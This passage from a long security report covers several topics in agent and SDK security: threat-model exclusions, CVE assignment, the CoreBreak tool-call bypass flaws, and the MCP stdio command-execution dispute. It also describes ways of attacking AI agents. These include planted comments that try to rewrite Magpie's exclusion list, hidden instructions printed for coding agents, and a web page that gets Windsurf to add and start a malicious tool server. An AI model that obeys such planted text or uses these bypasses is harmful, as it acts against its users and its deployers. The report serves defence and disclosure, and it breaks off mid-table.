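The exception is also narrower than a user might expect. It covers promises about credentials and the checking programs, but not Magpie's promise to keep unpublished vulnerability reports private. If the package copied such a report to a public GitHub page, the triager would apparently close the case at step 4, even though Magpie's maintainers also rate that kind of leak as critical. This may be deliberate, since they say Magpie does not inspect what is sent to an approved host. Still, they could state this limit next to the promise.

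### Testing the exclusions on past reports

Before publishing the threat model, Magpie's maintainers tested it on about 40 of the project's past issues, code changes and alerts from the code scanner CodeQL. They routed these items blind, presumably without looking up how each had ended. Three exclusions in the draft would have closed reports of flaws that the project had fixed.

The draft's first exclusion listed the tools for developing Magpie itself as unsupported. One of them, a test runner, had followed file links out of the sandbox on contributors' machines, and the maintainers had fixed it. The second exclusion concerned rules that block shell commands by pattern. Magpie's warning that these rules are only advisory is correct, but the draft also excluded rules on the harness's own file tools, which the harness does enforce. The third was a disclaimer about vetted-ops, the program that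 performs only a fixed list of operations. Its limits on which skill may request which operation won't stop a determined agent, as the maintainers admit, but the disclaimer also covered vetted-ops' policy file, which an agent had once been able to edit.

In all three cases, the maintainers had a good reason to exclude one thing, but their wording also excluded something related. This mistake is easy to make and hard to spot by rereading, because the wording is correct for the case they had in mind.

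Two more exclusions then proved too broad in review. The first was Magpie's disclaimer that its container-gateway, which controls which containers an agent can start or manage, is not a complete security boundary. As drafted, the disclaimer would also have closed a report that one project's agent could tamper with another project's containers, which the gateway is supposed to prevent. The second was the dependency rule, which could have closed a report of a containment failure caused by a dependency's code. The exception for malicious packages exists because a reviewer noticed this problem, which about 40 real cases had not revealed.

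The main limit of such a test is that a project's history contains only the flaws that someone found and reported. The test can't reveal when an exclusion wrongly rules out a kind of attack nobody has tried yet. Magpie is a young project with no published advisories, and agents are new enough that many kinds of attack on them probably haven't been tried.

The test also mainly checks whether the threat model wrongly closes valid reports. It can hardly show whether the threat model rejects invalid ones, because nearly all the past items were genuine flaws. The maintainers then adjusted the threat model to fit the results, narrowing the exclusions and adding five claims to cover gaps the test had exposed. Every fixed item now stays open, which is reassuring, but the same result on new reports would be stronger evidence.

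The test is probably most useful as a guard against later changes. Magpie's procedure for updating the threat model reruns the fixed reports against each proposed change. If a change would close one of them, the maintainers can resolve the conflict only by narrowing the text. They have in mind an attack in which a reporter whose finding they rejected could plant a comment telling Magpie's agent to add that class of finding to the known non-findings. Since that list comes first, one bad entry would override every claim below it. Each new entry must therefore cite a statement already in the threat model.

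### When scanners read the exclusions

Magpie's threat model follows the structure of a 19-section rubric from Alpha-Omega, which funds security work on open-source software. The early sections state the software's version, its purpose and what is out of scope. The middle sections cover its inputs, outputs, dependencies and possible attackers. Later sections cover the claims, the disclaimers and the duties of whoever runs the software. The list of outcomes is near the end, followed by open questions.

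The rubric also gives standard names for the symptoms of a broken claim, such as a crash or an information leak. Its terms for memory errors don't suit a collection of written instructions and small programs, so Magpie's maintainers added three symptoms: an action that nobody approved, a bypassed check, and code that runs where it shouldn't.

A standard structure makes threat models easier for human triagers to use, and AI scanners now read them too. In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 of its repositories in three days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Committees responsible for more than 180 repositories had signed up to prepare threat models, using a skill that Alpha-Omega contributed, and the Foundation's security team reviewed each one. According to the Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, a scan with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less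 than one without, because the scanner didn't have to rediscover documented design decisions.

Scanners can also use a much simpler document. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, publish a list of 16 kinds of bug that they don't consider security issues, with a paragraph of reasoning for each. In May 2026, AI scanners working on curl's code used the list to sort their findings. One scanner demonstrated that a long enough configuration file could crash the program, but filed the crash as an ordinary bug because an attacker would first have to get the user to run curl with that file. The reasoning lets a scanner apply the list to cases that the maintainers didn't foresee.

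At least 500 or so repositories contain some kind of threat-model file, but the files' names and locations vary so much that a scanner has to search for them. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) advise maintainers to write down their threat model and the configurations they rule out, partly so they can cite these when they decline a report.

Over-broad exclusions are more dangerous when scanners apply them, because a person can dispute a wrongly closed report, but there may be nobody to object when a scanner silently drops a finding. The curl scanners avoided this by moving excluded findings to another list, where a maintainer could still read them. The Foundation's saving of a fifth is welcome, but it doesn't show how many real flaws, if any, the scanner skipped because a threat model excluded them.

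Apache Groovy, a programming language for the Java platform, has a threat model with similar outcomes but less rigid exclusions. The exclusions apply only "by default", and the maintainers still assess each report for behaviour that would surprise a developer who followed the documentation. Groovy's instructions for scanners list each exclusion with the evidence that would override it. For example, a scanner should disregard a finding that depends on a malicious package unless an attacker can reach the problem through Groovy's own code in its default configuration.

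Groovy's maintainers ask people to report a dependency's flaws upstream, but they also check whether Groovy uses the vulnerable part. They then update or remove the dependency, or document that Groovy isn't affected. Magpie could add this check to step 4 without accepting responsibility for anyone else's code. In the sandbox example, the report would still go to the harness vendor, but Magpie's users would find out that their credentials were at risk.

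Two projects can also reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same incident, because their maintainers promise different things. In 2026, a release of a testing library printed a destructive instruction that was hidden from people at a terminal but visible to coding agents reading the captured text. Groovy's maintainers put such attacks out of scope, because Groovy only passes on the output it receives. Magpie's maintainers defend against agents steered by outside text, so they would accept a report that the instruction got past a guard in a way that broke one of their claims.

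The Apache Software Foundation recommends that whoever deploys the software build a threat model of the whole system, using the threat models of its parts as input. The lender in the earlier example needs one because its suppliers' threat models may not cover everything, even when combined. It should look in particular for failures that the wrapper's makers assign to the SDK and the SDK's makers assign to the application. Each project could correctly close a report of such a failure under its own rules, leaving the lender with the flaw.

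### Who assigns the CVE

Once someone has accepted that a flaw exists, the lender needs to know which of its components the flaw affects, and CVEs are supposed to make this clear. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out who assigns them. A CNA is an organisation authorised to assign CVEs within a declared scope. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier of the affected product, gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE.

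Two competing wrappers might both include the SDK whose update skips the wrapper for one kind of tool call. If both are vulnerable because they share the SDK's faulty code, the SDK and the two wrappers must share a single CVE. Updating a wrapper to the repaired SDK doesn't count as a new vulnerability, and any advisory its makers publish should cite the SDK's CVE. The lender can then see that two notices describe the same problem.

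The number of CVEs may change if the wrappers misuse an SDK that works as designed. Suppose the SDK offers a hook that runs before every tool call and an older hook that misses some calls, and both wrappers use the older one. Because the SDK could have been used securely, each wrapper gets its own CVE. If no hook covered every call, the SDK could not be used securely, and the whole problem would get a single CVE. A CNA that can't tell which situation applies should assign separate CVEs.

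The CNA's test resembles Magpie's dependency rule, but the two can give different results. Magpie's triager checks whether Magpie used the dependency as documented, whereas a CNA checks whether there was any secure way to use it. If the SDK's documentation recommended the older hook, a wrapper's maintainers could follow Magpie's rule and close the report as the SDK's problem, yet the wrapper could still get its own CVE.

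If the suppliers of the wrapper and the SDK are both CNAs, and the wrapper's supplier discovers a flaw in the SDK, it must notify the SDK's supplier and let that supplier assign the CVE first. If the SDK's supplier isn't a CNA, any CNA considering a CVE should still make a good-faith effort to notify it. Once a flaw is public, the SDK's CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't respond, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root must have another CNA assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw isn't public yet, a requester who disagrees with the CNA's finding that there is no vulnerability must use the CVE Program's dispute process.

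CNAs that remain unsure after a reasonable effort should assign a CVE, so that people at least have a name for the problem. But many weaknesses in the lender's agent will never get one. CNAs shouldn't assign CVEs to products that were never publicly available, which rules out the MCP server that the lender's engineers wrote for internal use. They also shouldn't normally treat the evasion of an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability, so a new phrasing that evades a wrapper's prompt-injection classifier normally gets no CVE. A bug that stops the classifier from running can still get one.

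Insecure default settings are harder to judge. CNAs should generally treat them as vulnerabilities, especially when they cause surprising behaviour, but may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. Microsoft documents its toolkit's allow-everything default, so a CNA would have to judge how widely known it is. If the lender relies only on CVE alerts, it may never hear about the setting.

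## Who fixes a flaw in the agent SDK underneath the wrapper?

The lender learns from a CVE that one of its components has a flaw. If the flaw is in the SDK, the SDK's maintainers write the fix and the lender installs it. The wrapper's maintainers rely on the SDK's code but don't control it.

### How often frameworks go wrong

In late 2024, the security firm Ada Logics began an audit of 25 popular open-source AI projects for Alpha-Omega. The sample included the frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, as well as training tools and programs for running models. Korczynski and Korczynski, who reported the results, allowed four hours of manual code review per project and found 10 flaws specific to AI in total. One of these let a user's message reach the model as a system instruction.

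They also checked how prepared the projects were to handle a flaw. Sixteen had no security policy, so a researcher who found a flaw had no instructions for reporting it privately. Twenty depended on packages with known vulnerabilities, although in a few projects nearly all of these packages were in example code. Only 11 used a tool that proposes dependency updates automatically.

Four hours per project isn't much, and the projects may have improved since. Even so, Korczynski and Korczynski found no sign that anyone had done security work on the 12 projects with no CVE from the previous two years. Those clean records probably meant that nobody had looked for flaws, which should interest anyone choosing an SDK.

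*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, by the layer they affect. The recurring weaknesses include mistakes in the safety check that decides which commands may run.

Two studies look more broadly at ordinary bugs. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) identifies 5,669 bug reports among 15,822 GitHub issues from five frameworks. *When Agents Fail* (2026) examines bugs that developers encounter while building agents, including 142 that involve LangChain, AutoGen and five other frameworks.

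Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, looked more closely at 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They gathered closed bug reports with a linked code change up to August 2025, taking only a sample of LangChain's so that it wouldn't dominate. They read 501 reports by hand and kept those that concerned a framework's core code, excluding failures caused by the model's mistakes or by developers misusing the framework.

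A quarter of the bugs were in the layer that connects the framework to models, more than in any other. This layer turns the model's raw reply into a structured tool call, so a wrapper that receives decoded calls depends on it. Only 47% of the fixes there came with a test, which makes it easier for the same bug to return unnoticed.

Some of the symptoms that Zhang and colleagues describe are especially harmful to a wrapper. A framework may run steps in the wrong order, ignore a user's settings or record an incomplete trace of what the agent did. If the SDK ignores the setting that connects it to the wrapper, the agent keeps working and the lender may not notice. An earlier study of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that bugs that made a feature work incorrectly were about as common (30.7%) as crashes (31.8%), though it didn't report the three symptoms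 above.

Zhang and colleagues counted only bugs that someone had reported and fixed, so none of these numbers is a failure rate. They also weren't looking for security flaws in particular. But they found that the frameworks fail in similar ways, so the lender probably can't avoid the problem by switching to another SDK.

### CoreBreak

An SDK is supposed to run a tool only when the model requests it. In August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber presented a group of flaws, which they called CoreBreak, that broke this rule in products from AWS, Google and Vercel. According to *CoreBreak*, a detailed account on the security blog trackr.live, an attacker needed something different in each case.

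The AWS product was the Bedrock AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs the agent loop for customers. A caller sends it a conversation to continue. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the last message contained a tool request, the service could run the named tool without calling the model. The caller had to be authenticated and could reach only the tools the customer had configured on that harness.

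Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open-source SDK that can ask for confirmation before it runs a tool. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker who could change the session's history could forge a confirmation. ADK didn't check that the tool belonged to the agent or required confirmation. It also didn't compare the confirmed arguments with the original request. AegisAgent makes this comparison using its hash of each approved action.

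Two packages from Vercel connect its SDK to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode, which run in a sandbox. A relay lets the agents use tools on the host machine. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* explains that the Codex package's relay recognised an approved helper program by its command line, so it could also accept requests from other code in the sandbox. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) records the same flaw in the OpenCode package.

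| Product | What the attacker needed | CVE | Severity | Repair | Action for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness | An authenticated account and a harness with tools | CVE-2026-18830 | 8.6 | On AWS's servers by 31 July 2026 | None |
| Google ADK for Python | A way to alter the session's history | CVE-2026-18236 | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, 16 July | Update the package |
| Vercel's Codex package | Linux, an active session with a host tool, and untrusted code in the sandbox | CVE-2026-64650 | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29, 10 July | Update the package |
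| Vercel's OpenCode package | The same as for Codex | CVE-2026-64651 | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28, 10 July | Update the package |

The severity scores use version 4.0 of CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 8.1 for the AWS flaw under the older version 3.1. Google's flaw scores higher than AWS's partly because it is rated as exploitable without an account. How hard it is to alter the session's history depends on how the developer built the application, so the risk to the lender could be well below 9.3. As of August, trackr.live knew of no public evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in a real attack.

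Safeguards attached to the model couldn't help with any of this, because the request bypasses the model. A classifier would have no reply to inspect, and refusal training would have no effect. A check on the tool call itself could still work, as long as the SDK's shortcut passes through it. If the lender's own MCP server returns only the logged-in customer's record, it doesn't matter whether the request came from the model or from an attacker. But a wrapper that judges calls by policy would still let through a forged request for something the policy allows.

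Vercel's repair is stronger than AWS's because it ties each action to the model's decision, however the request arrives. AWS's service now rejects a tool request that a caller puts in the final message, which closes that particular route. Vercel removed the check on the command line, and its relay now accepts a request only with a short-lived, single-use authorisation that matches the tool and input the model actually requested.

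AWS's customers got the fix without doing anything, but they have no version number to show an auditor. trackr.live suggests that these customers test the service with a harmless request for a nonexistent tool, then check the trace to confirm that nothing ran. Google's and Vercel's customers weren't safe until they installed the fixed version, but they can show an auditor its version number.

Going by trackr.live's release dates, Vercel's repaired packages were available 10 days before their CVEs appeared, and Google's 13 days before. With a seven-day cooldown like Magpie's, the lender could have installed all of them before the public announcements. Even if it had waited for the CVEs, the releases would have been old enough to install immediately. The delay still carries some risk, because anyone can compare two versions of an open-source package and work out what changed.

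### The code that AWS left unchanged

The managed harness is built on the Python version of Strands Agents, an open-source agent SDK that developers can also use without the harness. ThreatCluster's *CoreBreak Vulnerability Exposes AI Agent Frameworks to Unauthorized Tool Use* (2026), a summary of press reports, lists the SDK as unpatched. trackr.live examined the code in early August and found that it still skipped the model when the latest message contained a tool request. The SDK had no CVE and no fixed version.

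The reports are right about the code, but the SDK's maintainers don't regard the behaviour as a flaw. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* states that if the most recent message in the history contains a tool request, the Python SDK runs that tool on its next invocation without calling the model first. The maintainers reason that an agent treats its message history as trusted input, so developers should build the history from their own application's records. trackr.live describes the shortcut as a legitimate way to resume an interrupted agent.

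AWS takes the same position on AgentCore Runtime, its service for running customers' own agent code. AWS's *Security and access controls* warns that Runtime provides "no server-side protection" against such requests. The customer's code has to check that the prompt is plain text and reject or remove any tool requests. AWS still authenticates callers and isolates each session from the others.

For the managed harness, AWS took on part of this checking. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes customers responsible for validating the harness's input and warns that the harness adds no security layer between the caller and the machine. AWS could have cited that division of responsibility and closed the CoreBreak report as a customer's mistake, but it assigned a CVE and repaired the service. In its security guidance for the harness, AWS accepts responsibility for checking the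 structure of requests and leaves customers responsible for the content of messages, the model settings that callers can change, and the sources of any skills.

The CNA rules support assigning a CVE to AWS's harness but not to Strands, because developers can use Strands securely. But if the lender built its agent on Strands and passed structured messages from its website straight to the SDK, that agent would have the same weakness as the harness. No CVE would cover it, because the lender's agent was never a public product.

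Strands' maintainers have a point, since an SDK can't tell who wrote a message and the application usually can. But most developers think of a conversation as text and won't expect it to run a tool. The SDK could ignore a tool request at the end of the history unless the developer has switched on resuming. Applications that need to resume would need one extra setting, and the others would be safe even if their developers had never read the warning. The maintainers describe direct execution only for the Python SDK, so their other SDK apparently works without it.

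Their advice for applications that must accept history from callers is also easy to implement incorrectly. A developer has to remove tool requests from the last message and then check again, because deleting that message can leave another tool request in the new last message. Even a correct filter leaves forged tool results elsewhere in the history, and these can mislead the model.

AWS fixes Strands code when it accepts that the fault is its own. Between 15 July and 6 August 2026, it published three CVEs for the SDK's companion package of ready-made tools. In each case, a tool let the model set something that only the operator should control: the connection details of a memory store (AWS, *CVE-2026-15746*, 2026), a proxy setting that could send a credential to an attacker (AWS, *CVE-2026-18394*, 2026), and the label that separates one tenant's stored memories from another's (AWS, *CVE-2026-19111*,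 2026).

### Two repairs to the same method

Even when maintainers acknowledge a flaw, their first repair may not be enough. The install_packages() method in the AgentCore Python SDK installs Python packages in a sandbox where the agent can run code. On 17 June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) reported that the method relied on an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. A crafted package name could redirect the installation to someone else's server or expose files in the sandbox. AWS fixed this in version 1.6.1.

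Thirty-six days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) announced another flaw of the same type in the same method. This time a crafted name might let an authenticated user run arbitrary commands in the sandbox. All versions before 1.18.1 were vulnerable, including the one that had fixed the first flaw, so a lender that had updated in June had to update again in July.

Both bulletins include a workaround for developers who can't update immediately. In June, AWS advised them not to pass the method text from users or other outside sources, and to allow only a fixed list of package names in their own code. In July, it added model-generated text to the list of inputs to avoid. Developers who need to accept changing names should check them against strict naming rules before calling the SDK.

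The workaround therefore leaves developers to do the job that the SDK had failed to do. Some will do it badly, since even AWS's own engineers missed cases the first time. The workaround also makes the method less useful, since a developer may well have wanted the model to choose which packages it needs. But it had one advantage over the June repair, because a developer who restricted the method to a fixed list, and kept the restriction after updating, was already protected against the July flaw.

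Similarly, users of Google's ADK who moved to version 2.5.0 because of CoreBreak still had a vulnerability, which became public on 9 September. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026) gives it the maximum severity score of 10 and attributes it to another incomplete list of forbidden items. The vulnerability affects installations that use ADK's web tool with the testing library pytest, and version 2.7.0 fixes it.

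AWS also recommends in both install_packages() bulletins that users patch any "forked or derivative code". A fork is a copy of a project that someone maintains separately from the original. If the wrapper's maintainers had copied the faulty method into their own package, updating the SDK would not fix their copy, and a scanner that compares package names and versions with the CVE might miss it. Whoever makes a fork becomes responsible for repairing it, and the lender can find out about forks only by asking or by searching the code.

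### From a private report to an installed update

Suppose a researcher discovers the flaw from the earlier example, in which the SDK skips the wrapper for one kind of tool call after an update. The work divides roughly as follows, though a contract or the law may add to it.

| Stage | SDK maintainers | Wrapper maintainers | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Offer a private channel and confirm the flaw | Forward reports that belong to the SDK | Report what it discovers and keep its logs |
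| Repair | Write the fix and a test for it | Check whether their own promise fails and consider a temporary defence | Prepare an inventory of its components |
| Announcement | Release the fix, arrange a CVE and publish a workaround | Tell their users and cite the SDK's CVE | Check its versions and whether the flaw's preconditions apply |
| Update | Help users whose software the new version breaks | Test the new SDK and release a compatible wrapper | Apply the workaround, then install and deploy the update |
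| Follow-up | Look for related flaws that the fix missed | Review the temporary defence | Replace exposed credentials and test that the flaw has gone |

The researcher may not know which component is at fault, especially if the only symptom is that the agent showed someone the wrong loan. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) recommends that people reporting bugs record what they observed, what the model did to trigger it, and evidence such as the tool arguments and the log of calls. Maintainers can then judge whether the harness, the model or both need fixing. For the skipped check, the log would show a correct tool request from the model and no decision from the wrapper, which would point to a fault in the SDK or in the wrapper's connection to it.

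If the report goes to the wrapper's maintainers first, they shouldn't just close it. They know how the SDK calls their code and can often produce a small example that shows the fault without using the lender's data. They should send that example to the SDK's maintainers privately, because a public bug report would expose every other user of the SDK before a fix exists.

Where the SDK's maintainers publish a flaw affects how quickly users hear about it. Many developers rely on GitHub's reviewed advisories for alerts, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) describes two main routes into them: a fast one for advisories from a project's own repository, and a slower one for information that first appears in the National Vulnerability Database. Maintainers can therefore save users some time by writing a repository advisory, which takes little effort.

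The announcement also has to be accurate. The description of Vercel's OpenCode flaw says version 1.0.28 fixed it, but the list of affected products in the same record includes every version before 1.0.29. If a lender runs 1.0.28, a scanner that uses the list could flag it even though an engineer who read the description thinks it is fixed. Until someone corrects the record, the easiest solution is to install 1.0.29 or later.

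After the SDK is repaired, the wrapper's maintainers can unintentionally delay its adoption. If their package accepts only older versions of the SDK, the lender has to choose between an SDK with a known flaw and an agent without its wrapper. The wrapper's maintainers should therefore test a security release as soon as it appears, and ideally before, if the SDK's maintainers will share it in confidence.

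The last step is often the slowest. *YUL* (2026) cites a study in which projects with bots that propose updates upgraded 1.6 times as often as those without. But developers often ignore these proposals because the new version breaks their software, according to research that *DepRepair* (2026) reviews. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) also reports clusters of vulnerabilities around certain machine-learning libraries that had no effective way to spread patches. Its data cover machine learning in general, so they may not describe agent SDKs well.

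The lender can't treat every alert as an emergency. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that one in five releases on the public Python package index in 2025 was associated with a vulnerability rated 7.0 or higher. Checking whether a flaw's preconditions are met can help the lender set priorities. For example, if the lender ran Vercel's Codex package without any host tools, it could reasonably wait for its next regular update. It would need an accurate inventory to know this, and it should check again whenever it adds a tool.

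Customers sometimes have to do more than install the new version. For a Google ADK flaw in April, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) tells customers to redeploy the upgraded package to their production systems and to upgrade any copy of the web tool that they run locally. After a flawed AWS command-line tool wrote faulty code into customers' agents, AWS told affected customers to update the tool, then remove, reimport and redeploy the agent. After the proxy flaw in Strands' tools, AWS advised every operator who had configured credentials in the affected way to replace them, even without any sign of a leak. The new version prevents further leaks, but stolen credentials keep working until someone revokes them.

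### Should the wrapper add its own defence?

If the SDK skips the wrapper's check for one kind of tool call, the wrapper's maintainers could act before the SDK is fixed. They could release a version that disables that kind of call, or that refuses to start with the affected SDK. They have the most reason to do so when they have promised to check every action, because the lender relied on that promise when it installed the wrapper.

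A defence in the wrapper can also protect users whom the SDK's fix doesn't reach. Some can't install the new SDK because it would break their agent, and Strands users have no fix to install. If the wrapper rejected tool requests from callers, these users wouldn't each have to write the same filter, and the wrapper's maintainers could test the filter more thoroughly than most application developers would.

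The wrapper can defend against an SDK flaw only on the routes it monitors. A filter on the model's messages would not have helped with Vercel's flaw, because the harmful request came from other code in the sandbox. If the wrapper's maintainers announce a defence anyway, the lender may postpone the SDK update it needs.

A hurried defence can also break legitimate features. AWS's harness rejects a tool request in the final message but still accepts a tool result there, because some applications run a tool themselves and send back the result. A wrapper that blocked everything resembling tool data would break those applications. Each defence also adds code that the wrapper's maintainers have to keep testing, possibly for several SDKs, and small volunteer projects may not have the time.

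An open-source wrapper's code is public, so a defence released before the SDK is fixed may show attackers where to look. The wrapper's maintainers should agree on a release date with the SDK's maintainers, unless attackers are already using the flaw. They can sometimes release a general restriction earlier without revealing the reason.

On balance, a wrapper should add a temporary defence when the flaw breaks one of the wrapper's guarantees and the wrapper can block the affected route. The defence should specify what the agent may do, since lists of known attacks tend to be incomplete. For the proxy flaw in Strands' tools, a rule that checked only the web address would have passed the harmful request, because the address was approved. A rule that allowed only the arguments the lender's agent normally uses would have rejected it, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

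If the wrapper can't block the route, its maintainers can make it check the SDK's version at startup and warn the user, or refuse to run if the flaw makes its protection worthless. Refusing to run would take the lender's agent offline, so the lender should be able to override the refusal, but only with an explicit setting that leaves a record.

The wrapper's maintainers also need to decide when to remove the defence. The two repairs to install_packages() showed that a version number alone is a poor guide. The maintainers could keep a test that reproduces the original flaw, and remove a narrow defence, such as a block on one kind of tool call, once the repaired SDK passes the test and they no longer support the older versions. Even then, there is no reason to remove a fixed list of packages if the lender's agent only ever needs the same few.

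## What happens when the SDK's maintainers say the behaviour is intended?

In 2026 a dispute like the one over Strands arose over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), involving far more software. The official MCP SDKs start a local tool server by running whatever command the application gives them. OX Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, argued that this exposes every product that lets outsiders influence the command. Anthropic, which created the protocol, answered that the SDKs were working as designed.

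MCP has two standard ways to connect an agent to a tool server. A remote server receives requests over the web. A local server runs on the same machine as the agent and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that every program has. The client has to launch a local server itself, as the security vendor Penligent explains. The application gives the SDK the name of a program, such as Python, and a list of arguments, such as the file to run, and the SDK starts the program as a new process.

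The SDK will start any program. If the program isn't an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author also built an MCP gateway, criticises the SDKs for executing first and validating second. That order is hard to avoid, because the SDK can check whether a program is an MCP server only by starting it and waiting for a reply. Who chose the command matters more than the order of execution and validation.

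### What OX found

OX's researchers came across the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent whose users could add their own tool servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any command users entered there ran on the server. The researchers first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, then traced the behaviour to the MCP SDK underneath it.

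OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports the same behaviour in many other products, which had failed in different ways. LangFlow, an agent-building tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked and then let them add a local server with any command. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only remote servers on its web page, but its production servers still accepted a local one if an attacker altered the request. Flowise's developers knew about the risk and permitted only certain programs. One permitted program, npx, has an option that runs any command, so OX got past the restriction in one step. The coding assistant Windsurf could read a malicious web page, add a local server to its own settings and start it without asking the user.

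OX estimates that the problem affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in total. These are OX's own figures, and OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* also announces features in OX's products that detect the pattern. The download figure is the weakest of the three. According to flyingpenguin, it includes 73 million downloads of the Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* has 150 million in its headline but 50 million in its key findings, where the lower number is probably a typing error. A copy of the SDK is exposed only if an outsider can influence the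 command, and download counts don't measure how often that happens. OX has better evidence from six live services, on which it ran commands.

The CVE numbers in OX's main post also need checking, because the post lists CVE-2026-33224 for two of its ten products, the open-source applications Bisheng and Jaaz. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists Jaaz under CVE-2026-30616 instead, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) confirms that number. OX calls the Jaaz flaw critical, but INCIBE lists a score of 7.3, which counts as high. Tenable's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) cites OX's advisory as its reference, so the record confirms the number but isn't independent evidence of the flaw.

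The Bisheng number is harder to confirm. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) lists it as reported by a "candidate" and takes the description from press coverage. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026), a June entry, has no severity rating and leaves the affected product undefined. By contrast, GCVE's *CVE-2026-30624* (2026) is a complete published record for Agent Zero, another product in OX's table. The total of ten is therefore right once Jaaz has its own number, but someone looking up the Bisheng flaw in June would have found very little.

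### What Anthropic replied

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its findings in April. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how local servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default", according to flyingpenguin, which quotes the reply from OX's report. OX says that Anthropic declined to change the protocol's architecture, called the behaviour "expected" and considered the developer responsible for cleaning the input. OX also says that it told Anthropic it would publish, and that Anthropic didn't object.

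In another statement to OX, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic rejects the report because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". ITPro presents this as a reply about MCP in general, but it would be plainly wrong as a defence of the SDK, because an application can pass a command to the SDK without changing any file. The statement makes more sense as a reply about coding assistants, most of which ask before they edit the file that lists their tool servers.

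After OX's first report, Anthropic changed a security document to advise developers to use MCP adapters, especially those for stdio, "with caution", but it did not change the code.

Other makers gave similar answers. LangChain told OX Security that an application's author must validate untrusted input, and FastMCP's maintainers pointed out that the specification calls for a new process. OX names 13 projects that rejected its reports, including ones from AWS, NVIDIA and Google. Some argued that their users are meant to run code, others that they supply only a transport layer or that a sandbox contains the damage. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but an attacker inside one could still use the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

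flyingpenguin takes the similarity of these replies as a sign that nobody had thought hard about the threat. It could equally mean that the answer is correct. It isn't strong evidence for either view, since the same answer also saves each of these companies some work.

### A laptop and a web service

The maintainers have a good argument. The feature exists to start programs, and a tool server may be written in any language and launched in any way. The bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that they want a universal standard that doesn't restrict what developers can launch. Programming languages have long had standard functions for running a command, and when a carelessly written web application passes a stranger's text to one of them, people generally blame the application. As with Strands, the application has the information needed to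 distinguish text in the developer's source code from text submitted through a form on a public website, but the SDK doesn't. A check inside the SDK would have to rely on guesswork, and developers who trusted it might stop checking for themselves.

OX's researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the same danger. The record supports this, since more than ten products made the same mistake separately, and Flowise made it while trying to avoid it. Part of the reason may be that "add a tool server" sounds like connecting to something, when it means running a program. The SDK's maintainers understand this better than anyone, and they could write a safer default once for everybody.

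OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists. The SDKs could start only programs declared in advance in a file called a manifest. They could block high-risk programs by default and require a "dangerous mode" setting before accepting commands that vary. Marketplaces for MCP servers could require manifests signed by a verified developer.

Suppose one of the lender's engineers is testing the customer-records server on her laptop, and her own code fixes the command that starts it. Nobody else can change the command, so the SDK has no attack to prevent. A mandatory warning would only get her used to clicking through warnings. The maintainers are right in this case, and OX itself gives a fixed command as its example of intended use.

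If her coding assistant can rewrite the command, as Windsurf could, the command is no longer fixed. But the SDK would still receive an ordinary-looking command from an ordinary settings file. The assistant's maker is much better placed than the SDK's maintainers to prevent this, by requiring the user's agreement before text from a web page can change the settings.

Now suppose the lender runs a web service on which staff at partner firms can set up agents and add tool servers by pasting in a configuration. If the service accepts local servers, any of them can run any command on the lender's machine with the service's privileges. They could read the service's access keys and perhaps other firms' customer records. The maintainers are still right that only the lender knows who is entering the configuration. But the lender's developers may not realise how much access they are giving, so a safer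 default could help.

How much it would help depends on which default the SDKs adopted. The table compares two options across OX's four examples. The last two columns are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Product | How an outsider chose the command | If the SDK allowed only certain program names | If the SDK ran only complete commands registered in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
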